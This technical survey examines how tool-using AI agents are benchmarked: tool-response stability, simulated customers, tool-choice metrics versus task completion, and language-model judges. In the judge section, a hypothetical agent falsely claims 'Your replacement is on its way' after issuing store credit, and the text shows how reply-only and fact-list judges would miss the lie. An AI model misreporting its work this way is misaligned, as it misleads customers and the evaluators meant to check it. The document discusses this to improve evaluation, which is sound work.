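The ranking of models also changes from one hard benchmark to another. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer set of 74 difficult tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 34.4% and Grok 4.5 scores 17.8%, the reverse of their order on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues ran both models in the same harness, while the Terminal-Bench 3.0 results come from two different harnesses. This difference may account for some of the reversal.

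## Do the same tool calls always return the same results?

The same tool call can return different results on different days. A request for tomorrow's weather gets a new answer every day, or an error if the weather service has shut down. Two agents that take the same test a month apart may therefore face different tasks. Designers can prevent this by controlling where the responses come from, though this usually makes the benchmark less realistic.

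### Where tool responses come from

| Source | Same call, same response? | Realism | Cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | no | complete, including faults | thousands of tools are easy to connect, but fees, rate limits and repairs never stop |
| Recorded responses | yes, for calls in the record | real, but increasingly out of date | almost free to replay, but limited to calls that someone has already made |
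| Language model imitating the tool | only if the benchmark saves each response | plausible, sometimes wrong | works for any tool with a description, but most responses cost a model call |
| Lookup table, as in SLATE | yes | depends on what the designers put in | cheap to run, but every task needs its own entries |
| Working sandbox with a database | yes, from the same starting state | correct consequences in a simplified service | slow to build by hand, cheap to run |

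Recorded responses can be out of date after an agent changes the data. Suppose an agent looks up a promotion, raises its discount from 10% to 15%, and looks it up again to check. The two lookups are identical calls, so a record indexed by tool and arguments returns 10% both times. A sandbox returns 15% the second time because the tool reads a database that the agent has just changed.

### How ToolBench's tools went offline

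ToolBench sent its calls to live web services that Qin and colleagues did not control. By early 2024, many of these services no longer worked. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the original APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the caller lacked authorisation.

Guo and colleagues also repeated four of the original tests, using ChatGPT and ToolLLaMA, each with and without tree search, and all four scores were lower than the published ones. To see whether broken tools could cause such a drop, they switched off 10%, 20% and 50% of a set of working tools, and success fell considerably. A new agent could therefore look worse than an old one simply because someone tested it later.

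Their replacement, StableToolBench, puts a server between the agent and the APIs. The server handles each call in up to three steps:

1. It looks for the exact call in a cache of saved responses.
2. If the call isn't there, it tries the real API.
3. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples.

The server then saves the new response, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same response. With this server, switching off half of the tools did not significantly change the scores.

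The cache held 164,980 responses in February 2024, most of them from Guo and colleagues' own experiments. The records that came with ToolBench covered only about 12% of agents' calls. The full cache covered about 97% of calls by the older agents, whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, but only 76–91% of calls by newer agents. The newer agents therefore depend more on the simulator. Changing the simulator's version of GPT-4 Turbo or its sampling temperature moved some agents' scores by as much as four percentage points.

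StableToolBench also dropped the tasks that a panel of three language models classified as unsolvable, which left 765 of the original 1,100. Researchers still use the remaining tasks, for example in *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, September 2026).

### How faithful are simulated tools?

Guo and colleagues required simulated responses to be plausible, but not necessarily true. If a user asks about today's weather, the simulator only has to return a reasonable temperature. Three people compared real responses from 70 APIs with responses simulated by GPT-4 Turbo. They had trouble telling them apart and tended to find the simulated ones more realistic.

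But a believable simulated response can still change an agent's score. In the follow-up *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, MirrorAPI, on about 95,000 requests and responses from more than 7,000 APIs. They then tested the same agents on 158 tasks with the real APIs, with GPT-4o imitating them, and with MirrorAPI imitating them. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while scores with GPT-4o were much lower. The comparison covers only working tools, because they removed any task that needed an unavailable API.

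MirrorAPI imitated APIs from its training data much better than other APIs. Guo and colleagues compared its responses with the real ones using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100. For successful calls, MirrorAPI scored 74–86 on APIs from its training data and 36 on the others. GPT-4o scored 13 on those other APIs. BLEU penalises harmless differences, such as another plausible temperature, in both groups of APIs.

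The drop on unfamiliar APIs is a concern for larger simulators. Yue and colleagues built ToolEnv, which imitates 50,011 tools from API marketplaces, MCP servers and other public registries. A set of rules rejects invalid calls and adds occasional errors, such as rate limits and network failures. A cache supplies known responses, and a model with 14 billion parameters generates the rest. Yue and colleagues trained this model on 241,949 recorded exchanges, selected and cleaned from 747,226.

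Yue and colleagues count fewer than 12,000 distinct tools in those exchanges, so for about three-quarters of the library, the model has a description but no recorded response to learn from. They publish no direct comparison between ToolEnv's responses and real ones. They use ToolEnv only to train an agent, which they test on existing benchmarks, so unrealistic responses could make the agent worse but not distort its score.

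In long tasks, a simulator also has to keep track of earlier calls. MirrorAPI receives only the current request and the tool's documentation, so if an agent creates a promotion and later asks for a list of promotions, the new one may be missing. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, from October 2026, describes a simulator for customer-support tools that also receives the current state and the whole conversation, and updates the state when necessary. This helps, but a language model still has to keep the records consistent over many calls.

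Newer work tests such errors separately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares simulated responses with real ones on several criteria, including whether they fit the earlier calls. *MCP-Persona* (2026) replays recorded calls on simulated tools and checks whether the same calls succeed and fail. Even this check takes some interpretation, because a real server can report success while its response contains an error code.

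### Tools written in code

A sandbox keeps its records in a database, so it doesn't depend on a language model's memory. The main obstacle to using sandboxes has been the work of building them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had language models write 1,000 small applications, each with its own database, for about $57 per hundred. The applications have 35,062 tools in total, though an agent working in one application has only about 35. To save money, Wang and colleagues tolerated errors in up to 10% of what each stage produced. That may be acceptable for training, the applications' intended use, but a benchmark would need more checking.

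Even a sandbox can change if it depends on something outside it. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 43% of those tasks, a software package, public API or web page had changed since the benchmark's release. The researchers removed such dependencies where they could and locked the rest to a particular version.

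### Repeatable tools and repeatable runs

Runs can differ even when the same tool calls always return the same results, because the agent and the simulated customer in a benchmark like τ-bench still sample their words. For example, if the customer mentions the thermostat one message later, the rest of the conversation can change.

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most probable next token each time, which reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. Barres and colleagues ran every τ²-bench task four times at temperature zero. The chance that all k attempts succeed still fell as k rose, and fell faster for telecom tasks than for airline tasks.

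The tools and the scorer can also add variation. At temperature zero, Yue and colleagues' agent solved 49.7% of the StableToolBench tasks in one attempt and 59.9% in at least one of two. On 50 API-Bank tasks, both figures were 24%. API-Bank uses working programs as tools and a program to score the results, whereas StableToolBench uses language models to generate some tool responses and to judge answers. Much of the variation on StableToolBench may therefore have come from the benchmark, although 50 tasks are too few to be sure.

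Scores on the original ToolBench also varied. In three repetitions of one set of tests, GPT-3.5's pass rate was 33.0%, 31.5% and 37.5% when it worked step by step, and 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0% with tree search. Some of this spread came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts on which tasks were solvable.

### Errors by simulated customers

A simulated customer can make a task impossible by giving the wrong order number or asking for something its instructions rule out. Barres and colleagues had people check conversations for such errors, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Shi and colleagues did the same for the later banking tasks.

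| Domain | Conversations checked | With any customer error | With an error that can prevent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |
| Banking | 194 | not reported | 2% |

At these rates, even a perfect agent would score only about 87% in the airline domain. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in telecom to the customer's tools. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can check the mock phone instead of making up an answer.

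Error rates are easy to misread because some studies count conversations and others count single replies. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, reports that 4 of 312 replies were wrong, or 1.3%. If errors were independent, a ten-reply conversation would have a 12% chance of containing at least one error.

The score also depends on which model plays the user. In AppWorld-UL, an agent running GPT-5.5 scored 39.2% when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5% when GPT-5 did. That 5.3-point difference would be enough to reorder many leaderboards, though *AppWorld-UL* describes the variation between user models as minimal. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that τ-bench results depend on which model plays the customer.

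Some customer errors help the agent reach the right final state. For example, a customer may reveal information earlier than its instructions allow. *ARGUS* (2026) reports a false positive rate of up to 64.7% for flawed conversations that still counted as successes, with the worst results from weaker customer models. One remedy is to test the customer before testing any agents. For *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark in the style of τ-bench, researchers compared the error rates of several candidate models and chose GLM-5.2, which had the lowest rate with all three agents tested.

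A simulated customer that makes no errors may still be easier to serve than a real person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

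The models simulating customers tended to give all their details at once and to stay polite. 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A real customer might open with "Hi, I need help with a return", while a simulated one gives a name, email address, order number and date.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode". They are probably right, but the 14-point gap may overstate the effect. The human customers were paid volunteers acting out written instructions, and any who misread an instruction or gave up early would also have lowered the agent's score.

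### Why long tasks need repeatable responses

Tool faults compound over a long task, just as an agent's own mistakes do. If 2% of calls fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, a five-call task has a 90% chance of avoiding such a failure, but a 100-call task has only a 13% chance. A good agent will retry some of the failed calls, but two agents attempting the same long task will usually encounter different failures. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of random faults, but it is expensive for long tasks and doesn't help when a service has shut down permanently.

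Longer runs are also less likely to use only cached responses. If a cache covers 97% of calls, and each call has the same independent chance of being in it, a four-call run has an 89% chance of using only cached responses, and a 30-call run has a 40% chance. At the 76% coverage that one newer model had with tree search, the chance for a 30-call run is close to zero.

### What stable tools leave out

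Removing tool failures can change which methods look best. Tree search, which lets an agent go back and try another tool, nearly doubled ChatGPT's success rate in the original ToolBench. On StableToolBench in 2024, it raised ToolLLaMA's success rate from 33.9% to 46.6%. When Guo and colleagues replaced the tools with a version of MirrorAPI in 2025, tree search barely changed ToolLLaMA's score, from 22.8% to 22.9%, and slightly lowered GPT-4o's.

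They think the advantage shrank because fewer APIs failed, so the agent had less to retry. The judge had also changed, so this may not be the whole explanation. Still, a developer who relied on the 2025 results might remove a feature that would help when services are unreliable.

Simulated tools can hide delays as well. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on mock servers and warns that its measurements don't include the full response time of a live system. An agent that finishes on time with instant responses could miss its deadline with a slow service. In Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared when they extended the time limit.

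Benchmark designers can add failures back and keep the benchmark repeatable if every agent faces the same ones, as with PlanBench-XL's broken tools. The MirrorAPI paper suggests adding connection failures to its simulator in a similar way. Delays and changes to a tool's arguments could also follow a fixed script, so that a benchmark could test how agents cope with them while giving each agent the same task.

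## Does choosing the right tool at each step predict finishing the task?

Tool choice predicts fairly well which models will finish more tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular run will succeed. An agent can pick every tool correctly and still fail because it entered a wrong argument or stopped early. It can also succeed with tools that the reference solution doesn't contain. Benchmarks with large libraries often score tool choice anyway because a program can do this just by comparing names.

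### Scores for searching and scores for choosing

Suppose a seller's request needs three tools: get_product_details, create_promotion and create_promo_code. The agent searches the library and gets five results, with create_promotion first, create_promo_code fourth and get_product_details missing.

Recall@k is the share of the needed tools that appear in the top k results, so recall@5 is 2/3 here. Completeness@k is 1 if the top k results contain every needed tool and 0 otherwise, so completeness@5 is 0 here.

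A third score, nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), also rewards a search for putting the needed tools near the top:

DCG@k = Σ rel_i / log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (the highest possible DCG@k)

Here rel_i is 1 if the tool at rank i is needed and 0 if it isn't. The needed tools at ranks 1 and 4 contribute 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect search would put the three needed tools at ranks 1, 2 and 3 and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so nDCG@5 is 1.43 / 2.13 = 0.67. Moving create_promo_code to rank 2 would raise nDCG@5 to 0.77 but leave recall unchanged.

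A longer list of results isn't necessarily better for the model, even though it can only raise recall and a list of the whole library always has 100% recall. In an experiment with documents, not tools, *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that lengthening the list from 10 to 100 documents raised the search's success rate from 94% to 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50%.

Tool match rate measures the agent's choices rather than the search. It is the share of tool-using steps at which the agent chose the same tool as the reference solution, whatever arguments it passed.

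### Nine matches out of ten

Suppose a customer's new lamp arrived broken and the shop has to send a replacement. The reference solution takes ten tool calls, and two agents attempt the task.

| Step | Reference tool | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_customer | same | search_accounts |
| 2 | list_orders | same | same |
| 3 | get_order | same | get_order_summary |
| 4 | check_return_window | same | same |
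| 5 | get_stock | same | list_warehouse_stock |
| 6 | create_return | same | same |
| 7 | create_return_label | same | print_shipping_label |
| 8 | create_replacement | issue_store_credit | same |
| 9 | close_ticket | same | same |
| 10 | send_email | same | email_customer |

Run A has a tool match rate of 90%, but the customer gets store credit instead of a lamp. Run B's match rate is only 50%, but it still sends the customer a new lamp if its five substitute tools do the same jobs as the reference tools.

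The match rate is misleading here because it gives every step the same weight and counts an equivalent tool as a mistake. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that their count of wrong tools in ToolChoiceConfusion may penalise valid alternatives, because each task has only one intended series of tools. *CIPO* (2026) uses an LLM judge instead of exact matching to avoid penalising such alternatives.

### How Claude wrote SLATE

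SLATE, the online-shop benchmark that Wei and colleagues published in April 2026, reports both tool match rate and task completion. Claude 3.7 wrote nearly all of the benchmark. Wei and colleagues worked with experts to define 12 kinds of task, such as shipping, returns and pricing. Claude wrote requests of each kind, made them progressively more complicated, and then broke each one down into a written plan that didn't refer to any particular set of tools.

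For each step that needed a tool, Claude could reuse one of the 50 most related tools already in the library or invent a new one. It later merged tools that did the same job. The finished library has 1,000 tools with about three arguments each. The plans use only 253 of them, and the other 747 make choosing the right tool harder.

Claude also wrote the responses in the lookup table. An agent works through the plan one step at a time and has to recognise which steps need no tool. It completes the task if its final result exactly matches the recorded one, whatever tools it used.

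### Equal success with half the matches

The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Claude: tools matched | Claude: tasks completed | Qwen: tools matched | Qwen: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 66.4 | 29.3 | 30.0 | 29.3 |
| Reflexion | 61.5 | 44.7 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| Entropy-guided branching | 68.5 | 54.0 | 33.6 | 51.3 |

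With ReAct, the simplest method, the agent goes through the plan once. Claude matched more than twice as many tools as Qwen, yet the two models completed the same share of tasks. If every mismatch made a task fail and errors were independent, a model that matched 30% of tools would complete a five-call task 0.2% of the time. Most of Qwen's mismatches must therefore have been harmless or concentrated in tasks it failed anyway.

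Reflexion lets the model try again after a failure, using its own notes on what went wrong. It lowered Claude's match rate by 5 points and raised its completion rate by 15 points.

Entropy-guided branching is Wei and colleagues' own method. The model chooses ten times at each step, and the agent uses the most common choice. If the final result is wrong, the agent returns to the step where the ten choices varied most and tries an alternative.

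Wei and colleagues also looked at how this method rescued failed tasks, using a version that reads Qwen's probabilities directly instead of sampling ten choices. The first pass through the plan failed in 114 cases, and branching corrected 68 of them. In 12 of the 68, the agent switched to the reference tool. In another 21, the change corrected later steps. In the remaining 35 (51.5% of the 68), the new tool also differed from the reference tool but produced an equivalent output. A tool match rate would show no improvement at the changed step in those 35 cases, even though the task went from failure to success.

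### How far to trust the SLATE results

The exact tie at 29.3% is probably partly luck. Wei and colleagues report the same ReAct result for Claude in another experiment, which used 50 test tasks, so 29.3% is about 15 tasks. With so few tasks, the models' true completion rates could easily differ by ten points. The two ReAct entries also have the same spread between runs, so a copying error is possible. But with the other two methods, Claude is also far ahead on matches and at most three points ahead on completion.

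Claude's match rate may also be too high. Wei and colleagues warn that comparisons between models are less fair because a Claude model wrote the benchmark. A newer Claude may tend to choose the tools an older one would have chosen, which would raise its match rate without necessarily helping it finish tasks.

Comparing methods within one model avoids this bias, but the methods don't get the same number of attempts. Reflexion and branching are told when the final result is wrong and can try again, so their completion rates are pass@k scores, while ReAct gets only one attempt. If Claude had a 29.3% chance of completing each task, two independent attempts would already give it a 50% chance of at least one success. With Qwen, Reflexion made almost four times as many model calls as ReAct. The Reflexion result therefore shows that retries can raise completion without better tool choice, but not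 that choosing worse tools helps.

The simulator may be too lenient. The lookup table has entries only for correct calls, so an equivalent tool should normally get only a default value. Yet equivalent tools turned 35 failed plans into successes. Perhaps some of these tools have entries from other tasks. Or perhaps the simulator, which accepts differences in wording as well as format, sometimes treats different calls as the same. In that case, some of the successes might be failures in a real shop.

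The plan given to the agent matters too. It records a tool for every step, which makes match rate easy to calculate, but it also means the agent doesn't have to decide what to do next. To test how much agents rely on precise plans, Wei and colleagues adapted UltraTool, which had only tool descriptions, so that its tools returned results. They then made 10.5% of the tool-using steps vaguer, for example by changing an instruction to write a file into one to perform a file operation. Completion fell from 69% to 65% with ReAct and from 80% to 72% with branching. An agent without any plan would have even more ways to fail that are unrelated to recognising the right tool.

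In one experiment, when Claude could consult records of 50 similar tasks, its match rate with ReAct rose from 66.4% to 92.7% and its completion rate from 29.3% to 86.3%. An agent that matches nearly every tool will therefore usually finish SLATE's tasks. A mid-range match rate is a much weaker predictor of completion, because only some mismatches prevent the agent from finishing.

### Comparing models and comparing runs

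Matching should work better when the library contains few equivalent tools. *TRAJECT-Bench* selected 1,228 tools from the RapidAPI marketplace and removed those that did the same job. Its 5,670 requests cover ten fields, including travel, finance and music. Many come in a simple version that states what to do and a hard version that only implies it. For example, the hard version may ask for hotels with a good record where the simple one asks for hotels sorted by review score.

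The main tests give the model every tool in the relevant field. As *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out, the model mostly has to predict all its calls before seeing any results. Exact match is the share of requests for which the model names exactly the reference tools. Accuracy is the share for which an LLM judge finds that the final answer matches the recorded one.

The published results for ten models on the hard requests give a correlation of about 0.85 between exact match and accuracy, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise in perfect step. There are exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a higher exact match than GPT-5 mini (21.6% against 15.5%) but a lower accuracy (26.3% against 38.0%).

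Changing the method can also move the two scores in opposite directions. When Claude 4 worked step by step with ReAct, its exact match on hard requests rose from 44.5% to 46.3%, but its accuracy fell from 51.7% to 41.8%. *TRAJECT-Bench* presents this as an improvement in tool use, although only exact match improved.

In another test, Claude 4 worked with 20 tools that a search program had chosen from the relevant field. It named exactly the right tools for 3.1% of hard requests but answered 26.4% of them correctly, so it answered at least 23% correctly without an exact match. *TRAJECT-Bench* raises the possibility that some of these answers came from what the model already knew.

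*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on long tasks and newer models. It contains 403 Earth-science tasks with 77 tools, and many of the reference solutions take 50 to 60 steps. The answers are mostly numbers, each with a permitted margin of error. An answer within the margin gets full credit. Beyond it, the credit halves each time the error grows by the size of the margin.

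The correlation between choosing the right tools and this answer score was 0.359, so tool choice statistically accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the score. When each model's scores are averaged, the correlation is about 0.86, so the lower figure was presumably calculated across individual tasks.

The two figures are compatible. Strong models tend to be better at choosing tools, filling in arguments and interpreting results, so their average scores rise together. But on any one task, a single bad argument can make the answer wrong even if the agent chose the right tools. *AutoTool* (2025) also compared averages, which would explain why it found that methods with better tool selection consistently had higher final accuracy.

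Even average tool accuracy can fail to predict which of two models will answer better when their scores are close. In TerraBench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same tool accuracy, 35.4% and 35.6%, but GPT-5.5 got 21.0% of its answers within the margin and Gemini got 13.2%.

### When the search misses the right tool

An agent that has to search for tools can choose only from the ones it finds. ToolRet, the benchmark introduced in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool Savvy*, tests only this search step. It combines 34 datasets into a library of 43,215 tools, with 7,615 requests.

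Search programs did badly at finding the needed tools. The best one that compares texts by meaning had an average nDCG@10 of 34%, and its top ten results contained every needed tool for only 32% of requests. Re-sorting the results with a second program raised that 32% to 34% at best. Simple keyword matching beat several more advanced methods. One reason for the low scores is that requests share few words with the descriptions of the tools they need.

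These scores probably make the programs look worse than they are. Each request counts only the tools from its own dataset as correct, even though a tool from another dataset may work just as well. The ToolRet paper argues that similar tools usually differ in important details. For a request to find news in Chinese, for instance, a search tool with a language setting is better than one without. This is a fair reason to reject near-equivalents, but not to reject tools that are interchangeable.

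Adding a description of the kind of tool required raised the best completeness score to 49%. However, GPT-4o was shown the right tools when it wrote these descriptions, so they may contain hints that a real user wouldn't give.

Poor searches lowered task success. GPT-3.5 solved 50.6% of ToolBench requests that use a single service when it had tools found by a general search program, 11.4 points fewer than with the official list. Qin and colleagues had found no such loss in their run with ToolLLaMA, but their search program was designed for ToolBench. Training general search programs on ToolRet's 200,000 examples also raised the success of the agents that used them.

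*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies search as the main bottleneck for agents with large tool libraries. The benchmark has 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools on 70 MCP servers. The agent can search any number of times, and each search returns five tools. According to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, while most of the 12 models completed 30–50%.

Human annotators then assigned one cause to each failed run by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. In nearly half, the agent had asked for a suitable tool, but the search failed to return it. In one task, the agent needed to convert a YouTube video to MP3. The search missed a tool that could do this because the tool's description was about extracting audio tracks instead.

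The two models' success rates imply about 48 failed runs in total, so "nearly half" means two dozen at most. Showing one tool per search instead of five lowered Claude Sonnet 4's success from 79% to 64%. Showing ten made no difference, and a different search program changed success by only two points, which was not statistically significant. Mo and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the search approach itself, not its settings. An agent that can search again may also have little need for a longer list. Neither the "nearly half" figure nor the search comparisons show how many of the failed tasks the agents would have finished with the right tools.

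### The same tasks with the right tools supplied

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. It extends an existing simulation of a software company to 18,505 tools, of which 16,837 control Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Each model attempted 175 office tasks twice, once with a search tool and once with a short list of tools that annotators had chosen as sufficient. The table gives all figures in percent.

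| Model | Listed tools that the agent found by searching | Tasks completed with search | Tasks completed with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69.7 | 39.4 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.0 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5 | 58.7 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| o3 | 53.1 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.9 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8 | 22.9 | 38.9 |

Models that found more of the listed tools generally completed more tasks, with a correlation of about 0.9. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 found nearly the same share of the tools, and having to search lowered GPT-5's completion rate by two percentage points and Claude's by eight. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues warn against giving much weight to small differences in recall, because an agent can sometimes finish a task without all the listed tools. No model completed half of the tasks even when given the right tools, so most failures had causes other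 than search.

To see what searching changes, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined the 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the list but failed with search. In only three (12.5%), the model failed to find the tools, recognised this and gave up. In eight (33.3%), it used unsuitable tools that looked relevant. For example, it posted in a channel and tagged the person instead of sending a direct message. In 12 (50%), it found the correct tools but didn't follow the instructions. For example, it deleted only some of the code repositories when told to delete them all. The remaining failure had another cause. They suspect that searching fills up the model's context and makes it worse at following instructions.

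The apparent disagreement with LiveMCPBench depends partly on which failures count as tool problems. Including the eight tasks with unsuitable tools brings the total to 11 out of 24, or 46%, which is close to Mo and colleagues' figure. In another 12 tasks, the agent found the right tools but still failed, even though it had completed those tasks before.

Some of the 24 failures may be due to chance. GPT-4.1's success rates correspond to 63 completed tasks with the list and 48 with search, a difference of 15. If 24 tasks went from success to failure, nine must have gone from failure to success, and search is unlikely to have made those nine easier.

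The Azure tasks show the difference between finding one tool and finishing a job even more clearly. Ten simple tasks require a specific action, such as deleting a virtual machine. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of them, despite having to find the right tool among thousands. Seven complex tasks involve several connected services, and each model completed only one.

In one complex task, a web app was stuck on its loading screen because its database was using the wrong version of an interface. GPT-5 never found the tool for reading the app's logs. It assumed the problem was with passwords and permissions, and kept changing settings until it ran out of budget. Claude Opus 4.1 read the logs and identified the incompatibility, but then changed settings in the app when it should have updated the database. A recall score would count against GPT-5, but it would not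 show why Opus failed.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Step-level scores are most useful for locating a fault after a completion score has revealed one. Low recall suggests a fault in the search. High recall with a low match rate suggests that the agent is choosing badly among the tools it found, or that the library contains equivalent tools. If both are high and completion is low, the likely causes are wrong arguments, a wrong order or stopping too soon. For example, PlanBench-XL's record of searches showed that most unhelpful calls in failed runs came after the agent had found a useful tool.

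Running the same tasks with the right tools supplied makes such a diagnosis much stronger. *TheMCPCompany* does this, and so does *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), which tests agents on a combined library of 1,897 tools. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) argues that a score obtained with search measures the search program as much as the agent, so its main test gives each agent a set of tools that includes the ones it needs.

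A model that does better when given the right tools may still not benefit from a better program for finding them. GPT-5 mini gained 16 percentage points when it had the right tools, but when Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tried two other search programs, its overall score, which includes partial credit, fell slightly, from 32.1 to 31.3 and 30.5. GPT-4.1's score rose from 37.1 to 39.5 and 41.4 with the same two programs. GPT-5 mini probably used search poorly in the first place, which a better program can't correct.

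Records of individual steps can also reveal failures that a final score hides. Bandi and colleagues found that o3 Pro made no tool calls in 40.1% of its failed MCP-Atlas runs, although the tasks required outside information. Fixing that problem requires a different remedy from fixing an agent that calls the wrong tools. Among stronger models, most MCP-Atlas failures now occur after the agent has obtained information, when it combines or reports it incorrectly. Tool-choice scores are therefore less useful for the models that developers most want to compare.

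Such scores can't replace a measure of completion, partly because many of them don't account for the agent's other actions. An agent could make all ten correct calls for the broken lamp and then cancel the replacement order. It would still have used every tool in the reference solution, but the customer wouldn't receive a lamp. GPT-5 made a similar mistake during one of the Azure tasks when it accidentally deleted a virtual machine, which can't be undone.

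## Can a language model judge whether the task was done?

Some tasks end in an answer rather than a change to a database, so a program has no final state to check. Several benchmarks with large tool libraries, including ToolBench, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, use a language model to judge the answer. This is quick and works with any wording, but the model makes mistakes, and how many it makes depends on how much of the run it is given and what it is told to check.

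### ToolEval

Qin and colleagues had no recorded answers for ToolBench, so in 2023 they had ChatGPT score the runs. Their scorer, ToolEval, reports a pass rate and a win rate. The pass rate is the share of requests that an agent completes within a fixed budget. For the win rate, ChatGPT compares two runs on the same request and picks the better one, based on factors such as how informative and accurate the answer is and how many calls the agent made.

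An agent could pass without giving the user an answer if it tried all its tools, got nothing useful and gave up. This was fair to agents facing broken web services, but the judge then had to decide whether a request was solvable as well as whether the agent had solved it. This is one reason StableToolBench dropped unsolvable tasks in advance. The win rate has a different weakness, because the better of two runs can still be a failure.

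ChatGPT agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of comparisons. This level of disagreement matters little when one agent solves most requests and another solves none, as with GPT-4 and Vicuna, but it matters more when two agents' scores are only a few points apart.

### What the judge reads

In the broken-lamp example, one agent issued store credit instead of sending a replacement. Suppose it then writes, "Your replacement is on its way."

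- A reply-only judge reads the request and the closing message. It can't tell this message from an honest one.
- A trajectory judge also reads every tool call and response. It can notice that the agent never called the tool for replacements, if it looks.
- A fact-list judge compares the closing message with facts that people recorded in advance. If the list says that the customer will receive a new lamp, the false message matches it.

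Fact lists are better for checking answers to questions than for checking tasks that change something. An agent that invents a share price will probably fail to match the recorded figure, but it can easily claim to have sent a lamp that it never sent.

### How MCP-Atlas scores an answer

MCP-Atlas is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, each with a list of claims that a correct answer should contain. Of these tasks, 98.6% need tools from at least two MCP servers. For each task, experts wrote a request that names no tools, solved it themselves, and listed the claims, which took an average of 4.6 hours. The lists have between 1 and 23 claims, with an average of 4.7.

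In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on controls for online advertising. The user also wants the start date and locality (national or international) of their own campaign with the highest engagement rate. The agent sees 12 tools and needs three, one to search for papers and two to search the user's records. The user asks about a single best campaign, but three tie at 15%.

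The judge receives one claim at a time along with the agent's final answer. It marks the claim as fulfilled (1), partially fulfilled (0.5) or not fulfilled (0). The answer's coverage is the average:

coverage = sum of claim scores / number of claims

An answer passes at 0.75 or above. The table scores two imaginary answers to the advertising task.

| Claim | Answer that gives only one of the tied campaigns | Answer that gives all three with the wrong localities |
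|---|---|---|
| Title of the paper | 1 | 1 |
| Abstract | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at 15% | 0 | 1 |
| Three start dates | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three localities | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coverage | 0.6 (fail) | 0.8 (pass) |

When the list has five claims, an agent can get one completely wrong and still pass. Nothing outside the list affects the score, so an agent loses no points for adding a false statement or for taking a harmful action along the way, such as deleting one of the user's records. The advantage is that the agent can take any route to the answer. Bandi and colleagues recorded a reference solution for each task, but they use it only to check that the task is solvable and to diagnose failures.

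Their published scores date from May 2026, so they don't cover later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows pass rates, in percent, for seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro, pass mark 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 61.8 |
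| GLM-5.1 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 56.4 |
| o3 Pro | 44.5 | 41.3 | 43.6 | 31.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 27.1 |

Changing the judge moved each model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Muse Spark came first and Claude Haiku 4.5 last with all three judges, but Claude Opus 4.7 ranked from second to fifth. The judges showed no obvious bias toward their own developers' models. The Claude judge gave Opus 4.7 its lowest rank, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked itself third while the other two judges ranked it second.

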